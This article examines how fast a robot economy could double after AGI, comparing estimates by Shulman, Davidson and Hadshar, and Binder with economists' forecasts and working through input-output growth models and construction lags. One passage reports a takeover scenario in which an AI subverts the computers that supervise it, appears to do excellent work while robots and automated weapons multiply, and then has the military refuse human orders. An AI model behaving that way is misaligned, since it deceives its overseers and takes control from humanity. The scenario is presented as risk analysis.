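# Materials, energy, chips and permitting as limits on industrial expansion after AGI

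## What a robot doubling time is and why its length is disputed

A robot doubling time is the time it takes for the world's stock of robots, or the output of an economy whose workers are robots, to double. The term is used in a debate about physical industry after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, at a competitive cost. Such an AI could operate excavators and machine tools as well as do office work, so robots could build more robots and the factories, mines and power plants those robots need. A robot buildout, which some writers call an industrial explosion, is the growth of such an industrial base, with machines in place of human workers.

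"Robot" here loosely covers humanoids, arms bolted to a factory floor and self-driving diggers. No single machine has to copy itself. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a set of factories that can reproduce only as a whole, by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

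Ordinary economies do not grow this way, because nobody can manufacture workers. A country that doubles its factories but not its workforce gets much less than double the output, so it has little reason to build them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories can make robot workers, twice the robots with twice the tools can make about twice as much, including twice as many robots, so growth compounds.

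An economy growing at a steady compound rate has a fixed doubling time, equal to the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the yearly growth rate. At a rate of 0.59 a year, the doubling time is 0.69 / 0.59, or about 1.2 years. Growth compounds continuously because new machines start producing during the year, so the economy is about 80% larger after twelve months rather than 59%.

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, or about 12% growth a year, according to Davidson and Hadshar. That pace reflects demand for robots as much as how fast anyone could make them. Two years would be fast for robots, but solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled roughly every two years while demand was strong.

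### The fast estimates

The researcher Carl Shulman gave an early public estimate of the doubling time on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, starting from wages. A factory worker might earn $50,000 a year. A robot with the same skill that works around the clock might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so if it costs $50,000, it pays for itself within months.

Shulman said the time a robot takes to pay for itself would diverge from the time it takes to physically reproduce itself. Companies today spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. If the whole industrial system is to double in one year, a factory has to recover most of its cost in that year, which raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. Shulman said mass production, better design and the end of human salaries could also cut costs tenfold or more, roughly cancelling that increase.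 He concluded that the number of robots would double in less than a year at first, with AI directing human workers and converted car factories building the early machines, and later in a matter of months.

The estimate relies heavily on the tenfold saving, which is a forecast about engineering that nobody has yet done, while the tenfold penalty is close to arithmetic. Shulman relied on that forecast further a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, where a doubling time of about one month for energy supply depended on solar power improving by roughly another factor of ten.

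Davidson and Hadshar estimated a first doubling time of about a year by two rough methods, one comparing the value of factories with their yearly output and the other calculating how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. They call the work a rough research note, and while the main text gives a first doubling time on the order of a year, a passage in the appendix gives "a few years". They also expect growth to speed up, because an industry learns to make things more cheaply as it makes more of them, and cheaper robots mean faster growth. From the record of other industries, they expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, starting at a year per doubling, the first three take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months.

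Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how short robot doubling times could become. Fruit flies, which have brains and bodies that respond to their surroundings, can double their numbers in days, and rats can in about six weeks. On this basis, the two suggest that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. These examples show that matter can copy itself that fast, but not that anything able to build a power station can.

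*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids such extrapolation by working from US government records of what each industry buys from every other. Binder keeps present production methods but replaces human workers with robots and computers. Assuming that all plants run around the clock, as in wartime, and allowing for construction lags, poorer ore and costlier energy, he gets the growth rate of 0.59 a year used above. If plants never stopped, the doubling time would fall to nine months. In the third part of the series, Binder lets industry choose methods that suit cheap labour and fast growth, still without new inventions, and gets a doubling time of four to eight months.

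Binder's 1.2-year doubling time assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes and already has the right mix of industries, heavy on machinery, metals and construction. Neither condition would hold on the day AGI arrived, so the figure is not a forecast for the first year after AGI. If owners reinvested only half of output, Binder finds, the doubling time would be about 20 months. And because the present economy is full of shops, offices and consumer goods, its overall production would take several years to double the first time. When a reader objected that computer chips would hold up growth, Binder distinguished between how fast the economy could grow from today's stock of equipment and how fast it could grow with today's technology but equipment chosen for growth. The 1.2-year figure applies only to the second case.

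### Why most economists expect far less

Economists mostly forecast that AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth, and often less than one. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by around 0.07 percentage points a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in 2030, a rate at which output doubles in 28 years.

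Binder argues that such forecasts amount to predicting that full automation will not happen. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly argues that most economists model AI as a tool that helps workers, while a model in which robots replace workers tends to produce explosive growth almost automatically. It cites work by the research group Epoch AI in which adding a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 to a standard growth model yields growth of 30% a year, a doubling time of about 2.6 years.

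The economists' forecasts are hard to dismiss quickly, because they stayed low even when Karger and colleagues asked them to suppose very rapid AI progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI and robots surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks and are as cheap and reliable. The economists' median forecast for annual growth in 2050 rose only to 3.5%. Their 80% range ran from 1% to 7%, and even 7% means a doubling every ten years. Experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

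Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. "Most tasks" falls short of all tasks, and survey respondents were told that regulation and social norms might delay the use of AI's capabilities. GDP also weights goods by price, whereas Binder counts physical output and declines to convert it, because machines that make everything would distort prices too much for any conversion to work. A robot industry that starts small could double several times before it had much effect on GDP.

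In the dispute that remains, economists make two arguments. The first is about tasks that only people can do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, so even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total production finite. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twenty-fold, more than four doublings, before workers run short. The second argument is about physical limits: according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, some economists pointed to scarce energy and chips, and to the many years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. This argument does not depend on how clever the AI is, and engineers can check it one input at a time.

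### Why the length matters

The doubling time determines how large an advantage a head start gives. Suppose one country begins its buildout a year before a rival and both then grow at the same pace. With a doubling time of six years, the leader always has 12% more robots than the rival. With 1.2 years, it has about 80% more. With one month, it has 4,096 times as many, a figure Shulman used in arguing that a state one or two years behind might be unable to resist. The leader in robots need not be the leader in AI. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses whether an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even after losing the race to AGI.

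Davidson and Hadshar write that a faster buildout would also, other things equal, let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman told Patel that an AI that moves early has few machines and must rely on hacking, stolen money, hired helpers or engineered disease, none of which needs a robot buildout. In his late scenario, the AI lets people do the building. It has already subverted the computers meant to supervise it, its work looks excellent, and governments and companies keep adding chip factories, robots and automated weapons. Eventually the largely automated military, which might be only months old, fails to carry out a human order.

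Shulman argues that distrust between great powers could lead a government to build robot armies that might turn on it. A country well ahead of its rivals can hold off from building them. As the others catch up, it can no longer do so safely, and its government may accept the danger because it fears being helpless against a rival that went ahead.

Some of this power could exist before AGI. Armed forces can automate with human workers and ordinary factories, and whoever gains control of the software, whether an AI or a small group of people, also controls the weapons. A long doubling time doesn't protect against that. It does delay the route through new industry and make it easier to see, since mines, smelters and power lines are hard to hide and take years to multiply. But in Shulman's story everybody can see the factories and believes they are on our side, so seeing them may not be enough.

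### Limits on rate, limits on size and limits by rule

The things that might stretch a doubling time do not all work in the same way.

Limits on rate slow every doubling, including the first. One is energy payback time, which is how long a power system must run to produce the energy spent on building it. Shulman cites studies that put this at about two-thirds of a year for the best solar panels in the sunniest places. Even if all the energy from such panels went into making more of them, the supply could not double faster than about every five and a half months. Another limit is construction lag, the wait between committing materials to a plant and getting useful output from it. Better technology can shorten both, but a larger economy still faces them.

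Limits on total size, such as ore, land and the heat the planet can shed, determine how many doublings there can be, but they may not slow the early ones. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the Earth's heat envelope, which leaves room for about ten doublings of energy use. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each needed as much power as a human body. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids had been manufactured when they wrote, so robot numbers could double about thirty times before reaching that limit. Ore usually runs out gradually. As miners move to poorer rock, each tonne of metal takes more machinery, so a limit on total size gradually becomes a limit on the rate of growth.

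Institutional limits include permits, land rights and trade controls. However good the engineering, the delays they cause depend on officials, courts and voters. Binder expects regulation to slow a buildout but not stop it, because a country that refused to build would see its neighbours grow rich. This is a reason to expect some country to go ahead, but it doesn't help estimate how long a mine or power line would wait for approval in any particular place. Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that AGI eliminates regulatory delay altogether.

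Lead time, the wait from order to delivery, includes both production time and time spent in a queue. Binder notes that a large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years for one. A ship's hull takes about twelve months to build, after a backlog of several years. Binder counts only production time, arguing that a queue reflects how many orders are waiting, not how long the work takes. That is the right measure for an economy that has already expanded its transformer factories. At the start of a buildout, the additional factories do not yet exist, and a sudden rush of orders would lengthen the queue before new capacity could shorten it.

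## How fast machines could copy the economy that makes them

Most estimates of a one-year doubling time compare the value of what machines make in a year with the cost of replacing them. If a year's output is worth half that cost, paying for a second set takes two years. The main difficulty is deciding which machines to count, since a robot factory is useless without the mines, smelters and power stations that supply it.

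### Two quick estimates

In an appendix to their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar count only US factories. They compare manufacturing's yearly value added (sales minus spending on materials and services) with the value of the factories' physical capital. They give the 2022 figures as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion but must mean trillions. Manufacturing value added for 2022 is $2.668 trillion in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series, which comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The bureau's capital figures, republished in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, include $788 billion for farms alone, so the country's factories cannot have held only $5.4 billion. The error does not affect the method, which uses only the ratio of the two figures.

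Dividing $5.4 trillion by $2.6 trillion gives a payback time of about 2.1 years, and Davidson and Hadshar take two years as the doubling time. But with continuous reinvestment, the growth rate is 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time is 1.4 years (ln 2 times the payback time). If 8% of the equipment wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.40 and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

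Davidson and Hadshar use judgement to shorten the doubling time from two years to "1 year or less". Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital goods, and robots would cost something too, but Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to outweigh this. They also think superhuman management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Most of the drop from two years to one comes from this management effect, which nobody has measured.

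Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates what a single humanoid robot could earn. US manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock would work three times the hours, and under expert AI direction it might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But, as Shulman also noted, that cost spreads the price of the factory over perhaps ten years. If the whole stock had to double in two years, the factory's yearly cost would rise fivefold. A robot would earn $480,000 in those two years, about enough to cover five times its original cost, so earnings and costs roughly balance at a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years, then allow for AI doing the design and management work that now goes into a robot's price, which brings the estimate back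 to about a year.

They are right to put less weight on this method, because it values a robot's work at today's wage, which employers would not keep paying in a world full of robots. A robot that earns less takes longer to pay for itself, even if it lays bricks just as fast. The factory method leaves out the equipment of the industries that sell ore, electricity and transport to the factories. Where those suppliers tie up more capital per dollar than factories do, copying the whole supply chain takes longer than copying the factories alone.

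### Counting the suppliers

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to track such chains. Each industry has a column listing what it buys from every other industry per unit of its own output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. This is now called the von Neumann growth rate. Binder combines Leontief's tables with von Neumann's calculation.

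The calculation starts from an accounting identity, which requires that everything produced goes somewhere:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x lists every industry's yearly output. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel that goes into cars. Dx is the equipment that replaces worn-out equipment. B contains each industry's capital intensity, meaning the stock of machines and buildings it needs per unit of yearly output, so B(dx/dt) is the new equipment that growth requires. The rest, c, goes to households. Binder leaves out exports.

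To find the fastest growth, set c to zero and suppose that every industry grows at the same rate g. The identity becomes:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

The identity matrix I leaves x unchanged, so the left side is the output that remains after industries use some of it for production and repairs, and the right side is the equipment needed to grow at rate g. If all industries depend on one another, only one value of g allows positive output in every industry. Solving for g also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that growth rate.

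Suppose an economy has only two goods, machines and materials. Making one machine a year takes a stock of one machine and uses up 0.3 units of materials, while making one unit of materials a year takes two machines and uses up 0.1 units of materials. To make 300 machines a year, the economy needs 100 units of materials a year, 90 for the machines and 10 for producing the materials themselves. It needs 300 machines to make machines and 200 to make materials, or 500 in all. Adding 300 machines a year to a stock of 500 is a growth rate of 0.6 a year, which doubles the stock in 1.2 years. Counting only the machines that make machines would give a growth rate of 1. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, 50 of the 300 new ones are replacements and the growth rate falls to 0.5.

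Now suppose that nothing wears out but producing a unit of materials takes six machines instead of two, perhaps because the ore is poorer. The same output then needs 900 machines, and growth falls to 0.33 a year, a doubling time of 2.1 years. Tripling the equipment needed to produce materials cuts growth by less than half, because the machine factories need no more equipment than before. How much a scarce material slows growth therefore depends on the share of the economy's equipment used to supply it.

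A bad mix also slows growth. If only 100 of the original 500 machines made materials, the economy would have 50 units a year, with 45 left for making machines. That is enough for 150 machines, so growth would start at 0.3 a year, and 250 machines would stand idle. Today's economy is much further from the ideal mix, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that its first doubling would take about five years.

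### What the US figures give

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves the equation for 398 US industries using tables for 2017, the most recent available at that level of detail. He counts the $27 trillion of buildings and equipment that private companies own and adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, since industry could not run without them.

With free labour and today's operating hours, the growth rate is 0.61 a year, and it rises if plants are run more intensively. Binder takes two higher levels of use from a Census Bureau survey of manufacturers. The first is full capacity within existing shifts. The second is emergency utilisation, the wartime level behind his 1.2-year figure, which allows for realistic maintenance stops. He also calculates a theoretical maximum with no stops, and uses other official figures for mining, power and construction.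 The table shows how the growth rate changes as he subtracts one cost after another.

| Yearly growth rate | Today's hours | Full capacity in existing shifts | Emergency utilisation | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| After robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| After costlier ore and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| After construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
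| After household consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy that reinvests everything to grow at a rate of between 0.59 and 0.95 per year. If plants kept today's operating hours, the same economy would take about a year and a half to double. Operating hours affect growth more than the costs of labour, ore, energy and waiting combined. Those four costs cut the growth rate at emergency utilisation by about a third, while moving from today's hours to non-stop operation more than doubles the final rate. Faster wear has little effect. If equipment wore out in proportion to use, the growth rate with free labour at emergency utilisation would be only 2.5 percentage points lower.

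In the fastest-growing economy, construction would make up about a fifth of output, against 5% today, and machinery 17%, against 1%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, because Binder assumes that robots and computing are cheap relative to the labour they replace. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the work of four full-time employees, since it hardly stops. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, and does the mental work of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude.

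If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.46, before any allowance for lags or costlier ore and energy. This is plausible for robot bodies, since Binder puts current prices in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Writing later for a general audience, Binder said that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly", which is hard to reconcile with a fall of two-fifths. If the other deductions reduced the rate by the same proportion as in his central case, it would end up near 0.34, with a doubling time of about two years, which is still far faster than any economy has grown. Replying to comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could be a strong drag on growth, though he expected them to fall quickly.

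Repeating the calculation for 18 rich countries gives similar results. The tables are coarser, with 45 industries each, and assume free labour. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data Binder considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The US rate is also 0.54 by this method, compared with 0.61 using the detailed tables, so the coarser tables probably understate growth slightly. The comparison shows that the US result isn't due to something unusual about US industry. Binder could not find reliable data for China, the country that would matter most in a race to build factories. He guesses that its rate would be somewhat higher, since its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

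The last row of the table allows for people consuming part of what the machines make. Binder uses a standard formula in which a planner weighs consumption now against more of it later and chooses a growth rate of (g − ρ) / η. Here g is the von Neumann rate, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A patient planner reinvests nearly everything if η is 1 and half if η is 2. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. In Binder's illustration, consumption lowers growth at emergency utilisation from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

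Binder's estimate that an economy reinvesting half its output would double in 20 months is more optimistic. It implies a growth rate of about 0.83 a year with full reinvestment, close to the figures before any deduction for construction lags or costlier ore and energy. If the full-reinvestment rate were 0.59, an economy reinvesting half its output would double in about 28 months.

### Cheaper machines and older methods

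All these rates are based on the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. Binder gets a shorter doubling time of four to eight months (a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year) by letting companies choose again among methods in current or past use.

He is most confident about removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs, payroll departments and lunches. Without them the growth rate is 0.88 a year, which means doubling every nine and a half months. That figure already leaves out regulatory delay and assumes all building goes as fast as the best current projects.

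Better management could speed up this copying somewhat. The best tenth of US plants get at least 50% more output than the average from the same inputs, and Binder supposes that AI could close about a third of the productivity gaps in manufacturing. Since labour would already be cheap, only the part of this gain that saves materials and machinery would make much difference.

The lifetime of equipment matters more. A company that can borrow at 5% does well to buy a machine that lasts thirty years. But an economy that doubles every year would be a billion times larger by the time that machine wore out, so it would hardly matter whether the machine still worked. Companies would do better to build flimsier machines with less metal and replace them sooner. They would also use more labour and less machinery, because in Binder's model robots and computers do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage.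 With all four changes, the growth rate reaches 1.28 a year, or 1.41 on more aggressive assumptions about how lightly engineers could build.

Binder gets even higher rates by bringing back old production methods. The speed at which the US economy could have copied itself has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it tied up less equipment per tonne of steel. With cheap robots to staff it, the old mill would be the better design. Binder found 97 industries whose products he could compare with those in tables from 1947, 1963, 1972 or 1987, and had a computer choose for each one the method that made the whole economy grow fastest. An old method comes with its old suppliers, so a 1972 aluminium smelter uses 1972 construction and 1972 law firms.

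Using old methods only for goods that can be compared reliably by weight or energy content, and also removing what exists for human workers, gives a rate of 1.12 a year. Using all 97 industries, along with better management and lighter equipment, raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84.

The upper half of the range depends on the least reliable steps. The AI model Claude supplied the limits on how far each kind of equipment could be slimmed down, and Binder has no measurements to check them against. Economists estimate how readily companies swap machinery for labour from their responses to small changes in wages, which are a poor guide to what companies would do if labour became 92% cheaper. For many of the old methods, Binder could compare only inflation-adjusted sales, even though a machine tool from 1987 is not the same product as one from 2017.

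Some of the equipment industry has added since 1947 may also be needed, for instance to clean exhaust gases or process poorer ore. Binder did not recalculate the cost of depleting resources for the new mix of methods. Much of the gain also depends on cheap robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, replacing a worker would cost about 80% of the wage rather than 8%, and labour-intensive methods would offer less gain. The case for doubling in nine or ten months is therefore much stronger than the case for doubling in four months.

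### How far to trust the method

Input-output tables have a good record at the job Leontief designed them for. In 1945 he used his to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That projection covered purchases of materials over five years of fairly ordinary growth. The figures for capital, which largely determine the von Neumann rate, have had no comparable test, because nobody has observed an industrial economy reinvesting everything and growing by 60% a year.

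The tables count dollars, and a robot economy would have very different prices. For a single well-defined good, this doesn't affect the growth rate. In the two-good example, the rate would be 0.6 whether materials cost $5 or $500 a unit, because the price changes the value of inputs and outputs alike.

The growth estimates are less reliable when one line of a table covers many different goods, or when dollar figures don't reflect physical production. Ireland's growth rate comes out at 1.14, twice the average, because multinational companies book profits there that have little to do with Irish factories. The US capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder assigns each of his 398 industries the average for its group. This can make a chip plant look as cheap to build as other factories in the same group. When a reader raised concerns about chips, Binder replied that they make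 up too little of total capital to hold back growth, but he conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector.

Growth also requires new plants, but the tables describe the average existing plant, which is less productive than the best. This makes Binder's growth rates too low. But he also measures capital at its net value, which is the cost of building it today minus depreciation. A steel mill that would cost $1 billion to build might be in the accounts at $600 million and still produce nearly as much steel as when it was new. A growing economy would have to spend the full $1 billion on the next mill. To the extent that old plants maintain their output while their recorded value falls, the calculation understates the cost of new ones and so overstates growth. Binder notes a partial offset. A large share of depreciation reflects machines becoming obsolete, which would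 not happen if technology stopped changing, so he probably overestimates the cost of replacements.

Assuming fixed production methods makes the estimate partly cautious, since companies facing a shortage would look for substitutes. It also makes the estimate partly generous, because Binder's equation has constant returns to scale, so twice as many machines with twice the materials always make twice as much. He relaxes this only by raising the cost of mining and energy. Whether returns to scale are constant is an old question in growth theory, and one of the earlier papers he cites in support takes the opposite view.

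In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson found that an economy where machines could do human jobs would grow by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months, compared with 4.3% a year without such machines. This fast growth depends on falling computer prices, so it gives less independent support to Binder's result than it appears to. Hanson assumed diminishing returns. In his main example, doubling every kind of machine raises output by only about 71%, so copying alone would never produce explosive growth. Computer prices halve every two years in that example, and intelligent machines make computers a much larger part of the economy, so each fall in price adds more to growth. If computer prices stopped falling, his equation would give about 4.3% a year even with machine intelligence.

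Hanson also assumed that machines appear instantly and never wear out. He meant his assumptions about technology and returns to be conservative, and growth in his model is much faster if progress depends on production experience. His figure of 18 months is close to Binder's 14, but the two come from quite different mechanisms, so Hanson's model, in which computers keep getting cheaper, doesn't support Binder's result.

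The Forethought estimates are not a separate check either, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting their factory method. The broader claim that growth would speed up a great deal has wider support. The economists Philip Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if machines did not also take over research. Their conclusion does not show whether output would double in one year or five.

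Treating the economy as closed is reasonable for the world as a whole, which has no outside trading partners, but it is a stronger assumption for a single country. The US rate is calculated as if the country could make everything its factories now import, using the production methods of the closest US industry. Even a part that nobody in the country makes is in effect treated as coming from a domestic factory that grows along with everything else. The figure of 0.59 therefore describes the world, or an alliance whose members together have every essential industry. It doesn't show that any country with robots and a friendly government could grow that fast alone.

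Even if all the numbers were right, an economy's owners might not choose to do everything it could do. Vasco Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that as long as people are in charge, growth depends on how fast they want more things, and that nobody buys a car every other day. Another reader answered that governments and companies might want factories for arms races or to remake the world to suit an ideology, and that neither aim has any natural limit. The first reader thought these were rather special cases, and not what people usually mean by economic growth.

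Binder's own answer is that countries would compete. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. That gives a country a strong reason to reinvest if it believes a rival will. But the gap opens that quickly only if both already have the right mix of industries and can finish new plants as fast as they can pay for them.

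## Factory construction and the first doubling

A new factory produces nothing until it opens, so construction time slows every doubling, even in an economy that reinvests everything. It slows the first doubling most, because no fleet of robot factories will already be under construction when AGI arrives, and today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal to build many quickly.

### How waiting slows growth

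Suppose that machines worth $100 can make new machines worth $80 in a year, and write this ratio, 0.8, as a. If each new machine starts work after a construction lag of L years, the machines that start work today come from the output of L years ago, when there were fewer machines. With K(t) as the stock of machines at time t, the stock grows at

dK/dt = a·K(t − L)

In steady growth at a yearly rate g, the stock L years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−g·L). The equation then reduces to

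g = a·exp(−g·L)

Because g appears on both sides, the simplest way to solve this is by trial and error. For a = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, g is 0.594, since 0.8 × exp(−0.594 × 0.5) is also 0.594. The doubling time is then about 1.2 years, compared with 0.9 years with no lag. The last column of the table gives the first doubling for an economy that starts with nothing under construction.

| Construction lag (years) | Yearly growth rate | Doubling time in steady growth (years) | First doubling from a standing start (years) |
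|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 4.3 | 11.3 |

With a ten-year lag, an economy can still double every 4.3 years, because it always has several generations of plants under construction, each larger than the one before. An economy that is just starting to expand has no plants under construction, so with a two-year lag, nothing new opens for two years. The output of the original machines then adds 0.8 times the initial stock each year, and the stock doubles after another fifteen months. The next doubling takes 1.9 years, which is already close to the steady pace.

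Long lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. With no lag, doubling the machines' productivity, a, would halve the doubling time. With a ten-year lag, doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 shortens the steady doubling time only from 4.3 years to 3.4. Halving the lag while a stays at 0.8 shortens it to 2.9 years.

### How long the wait would be

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same idea to the whole US economy, with one lag for buildings and other structures and another for equipment. A factory's recorded cost already includes some interest for the time its owners waited. Binder adds the extra cost of waiting in an economy that grows far faster than 5% a year. The table gives his yearly growth rates at emergency utilisation. They account for robot and computing costs but not for costlier ore and energy.

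| Equipment lag (years) | Structures: 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even in the slowest combination, the economy doubles in 18 months. Delays to equipment slow growth about as much as delays to buildings, because the fastest-growing economy needs roughly equal amounts of each.

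These lags are shorter than the construction time because materials arrive throughout a project. If a factory takes six months to build, the first steel arrives six months before it is finished and the last machine just before. Binder therefore counts the lag as half the construction time. His main estimate uses a lag of six months for structures, which corresponds to a one-year build, and one month for equipment. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most structures in three to six months, so his estimate leaves some room for delays.

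His example of current best practice is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which the company built in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, gives a figure of eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. The longer figure probably includes the time Tesla needed to install and test the production line. Testing adds nearly its full length to the average lag between investment and output, because by then the owner has committed nearly everything the plant needs. A six-month build followed by three months of testing therefore gives an average lag of about six months, compared with four and a half if investment were spread evenly over all nine months.

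For his faster estimate, a doubling time of four to eight months, Binder gives each industry its own lag and adds start-up time for nineteen of them, including metals, chemicals, cement and electric power. He assumes that AI could cut this start-up time to about a third. Some steps, such as hardening concrete and curing furnace linings, have a physical minimum time. The extra detail makes little difference to the growth rate.

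Binder chose to leave out regulatory time and order backlogs, and both omissions matter most at the beginning of the expansion. A factory built in six months would still stand idle if its transformer took three years to arrive. Waiting for a permit ties up little material, so an economy that has been growing for years could apply early and lose almost no growth. The first plants, however, would be delayed by the full wait because nobody would have applied in advance.

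### Moving industry towards machines and metals

The first doubling would take years even if plants opened the moment somebody paid for them. Suppose that investors put a share s of today's yearly output into a separate robot economy, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. If each dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, the robot economy catches up with the old one, and total output doubles, after

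ln(1 + g·k/s) / g years

The United States now invests about 13% of its output in buildings, equipment and housing. With s at 13%, g at 0.6 and k at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. Cutting s to 0.1% lengthens it to only 12.5 years, because compound growth makes up for a small start. Later doublings take just over a year each.

This assumes that any kind of output can be used to build the robot economy, but some output, such as haircuts, can't be used to build a steel mill. Binder has also modelled the transition in more detail, with 71 US industries. Each industry starts with its current capacity and can expand only as fast as the others supply it with machines and buildings. A planner chooses what to build at every moment, but must keep household consumption at or above its current level.

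If the goal is far enough away, the goods a planner wants in the end hardly affect what to build in the early years. The best plan is to move first to the mix of industries that grows fastest, then switch to the desired goods near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip will also go out of the way to use a fast road.

In this model, machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them relative to what fast growth needs. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries to double, because they are already large, which leaves less spare capacity to redirect, and because power plants take a lot of capital. Every other industry uses energy, so utility output is a reasonable measure of how far the whole economy has grown. The table shows how long each doubling of utility output takes, before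 allowing for construction lags. The last column gives the doubling time once the economy has the ideal mix.

| Assumptions | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | With the ideal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's hours | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Robot and computing costs, today's hours | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Robot and computing costs, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

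Construction lags lengthen the first doubling. If buildings take half a year to become useful and equipment takes about five weeks, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4. If the economy invests only half its output and the average lag is half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If it invests 30% and the lag is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

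Investing more than about 70% of output barely speeds up the first doubling, because at that point the factories that make machines are already working at their limit.

Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for parts wouldn't help much either. The country has about $50 trillion of these assets, but much of that is in housing, shops and offices. People are still using most of them, and a house contains little that a power station needs. In Binder's model, reusing these assets saves a few months at most, even if nothing is wasted.

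The estimate of four to five years assumes that every plant runs around the clock from the beginning. At today's hours, the first doubling takes more than four years even with no construction lag, so a slow change to continuous operation would delay it further. The planner also knows in advance what every industry will need, whereas real companies would sometimes build the wrong things. With only 71 industries, the model is even less able than the 398-industry version to show a shortage of a particular part.

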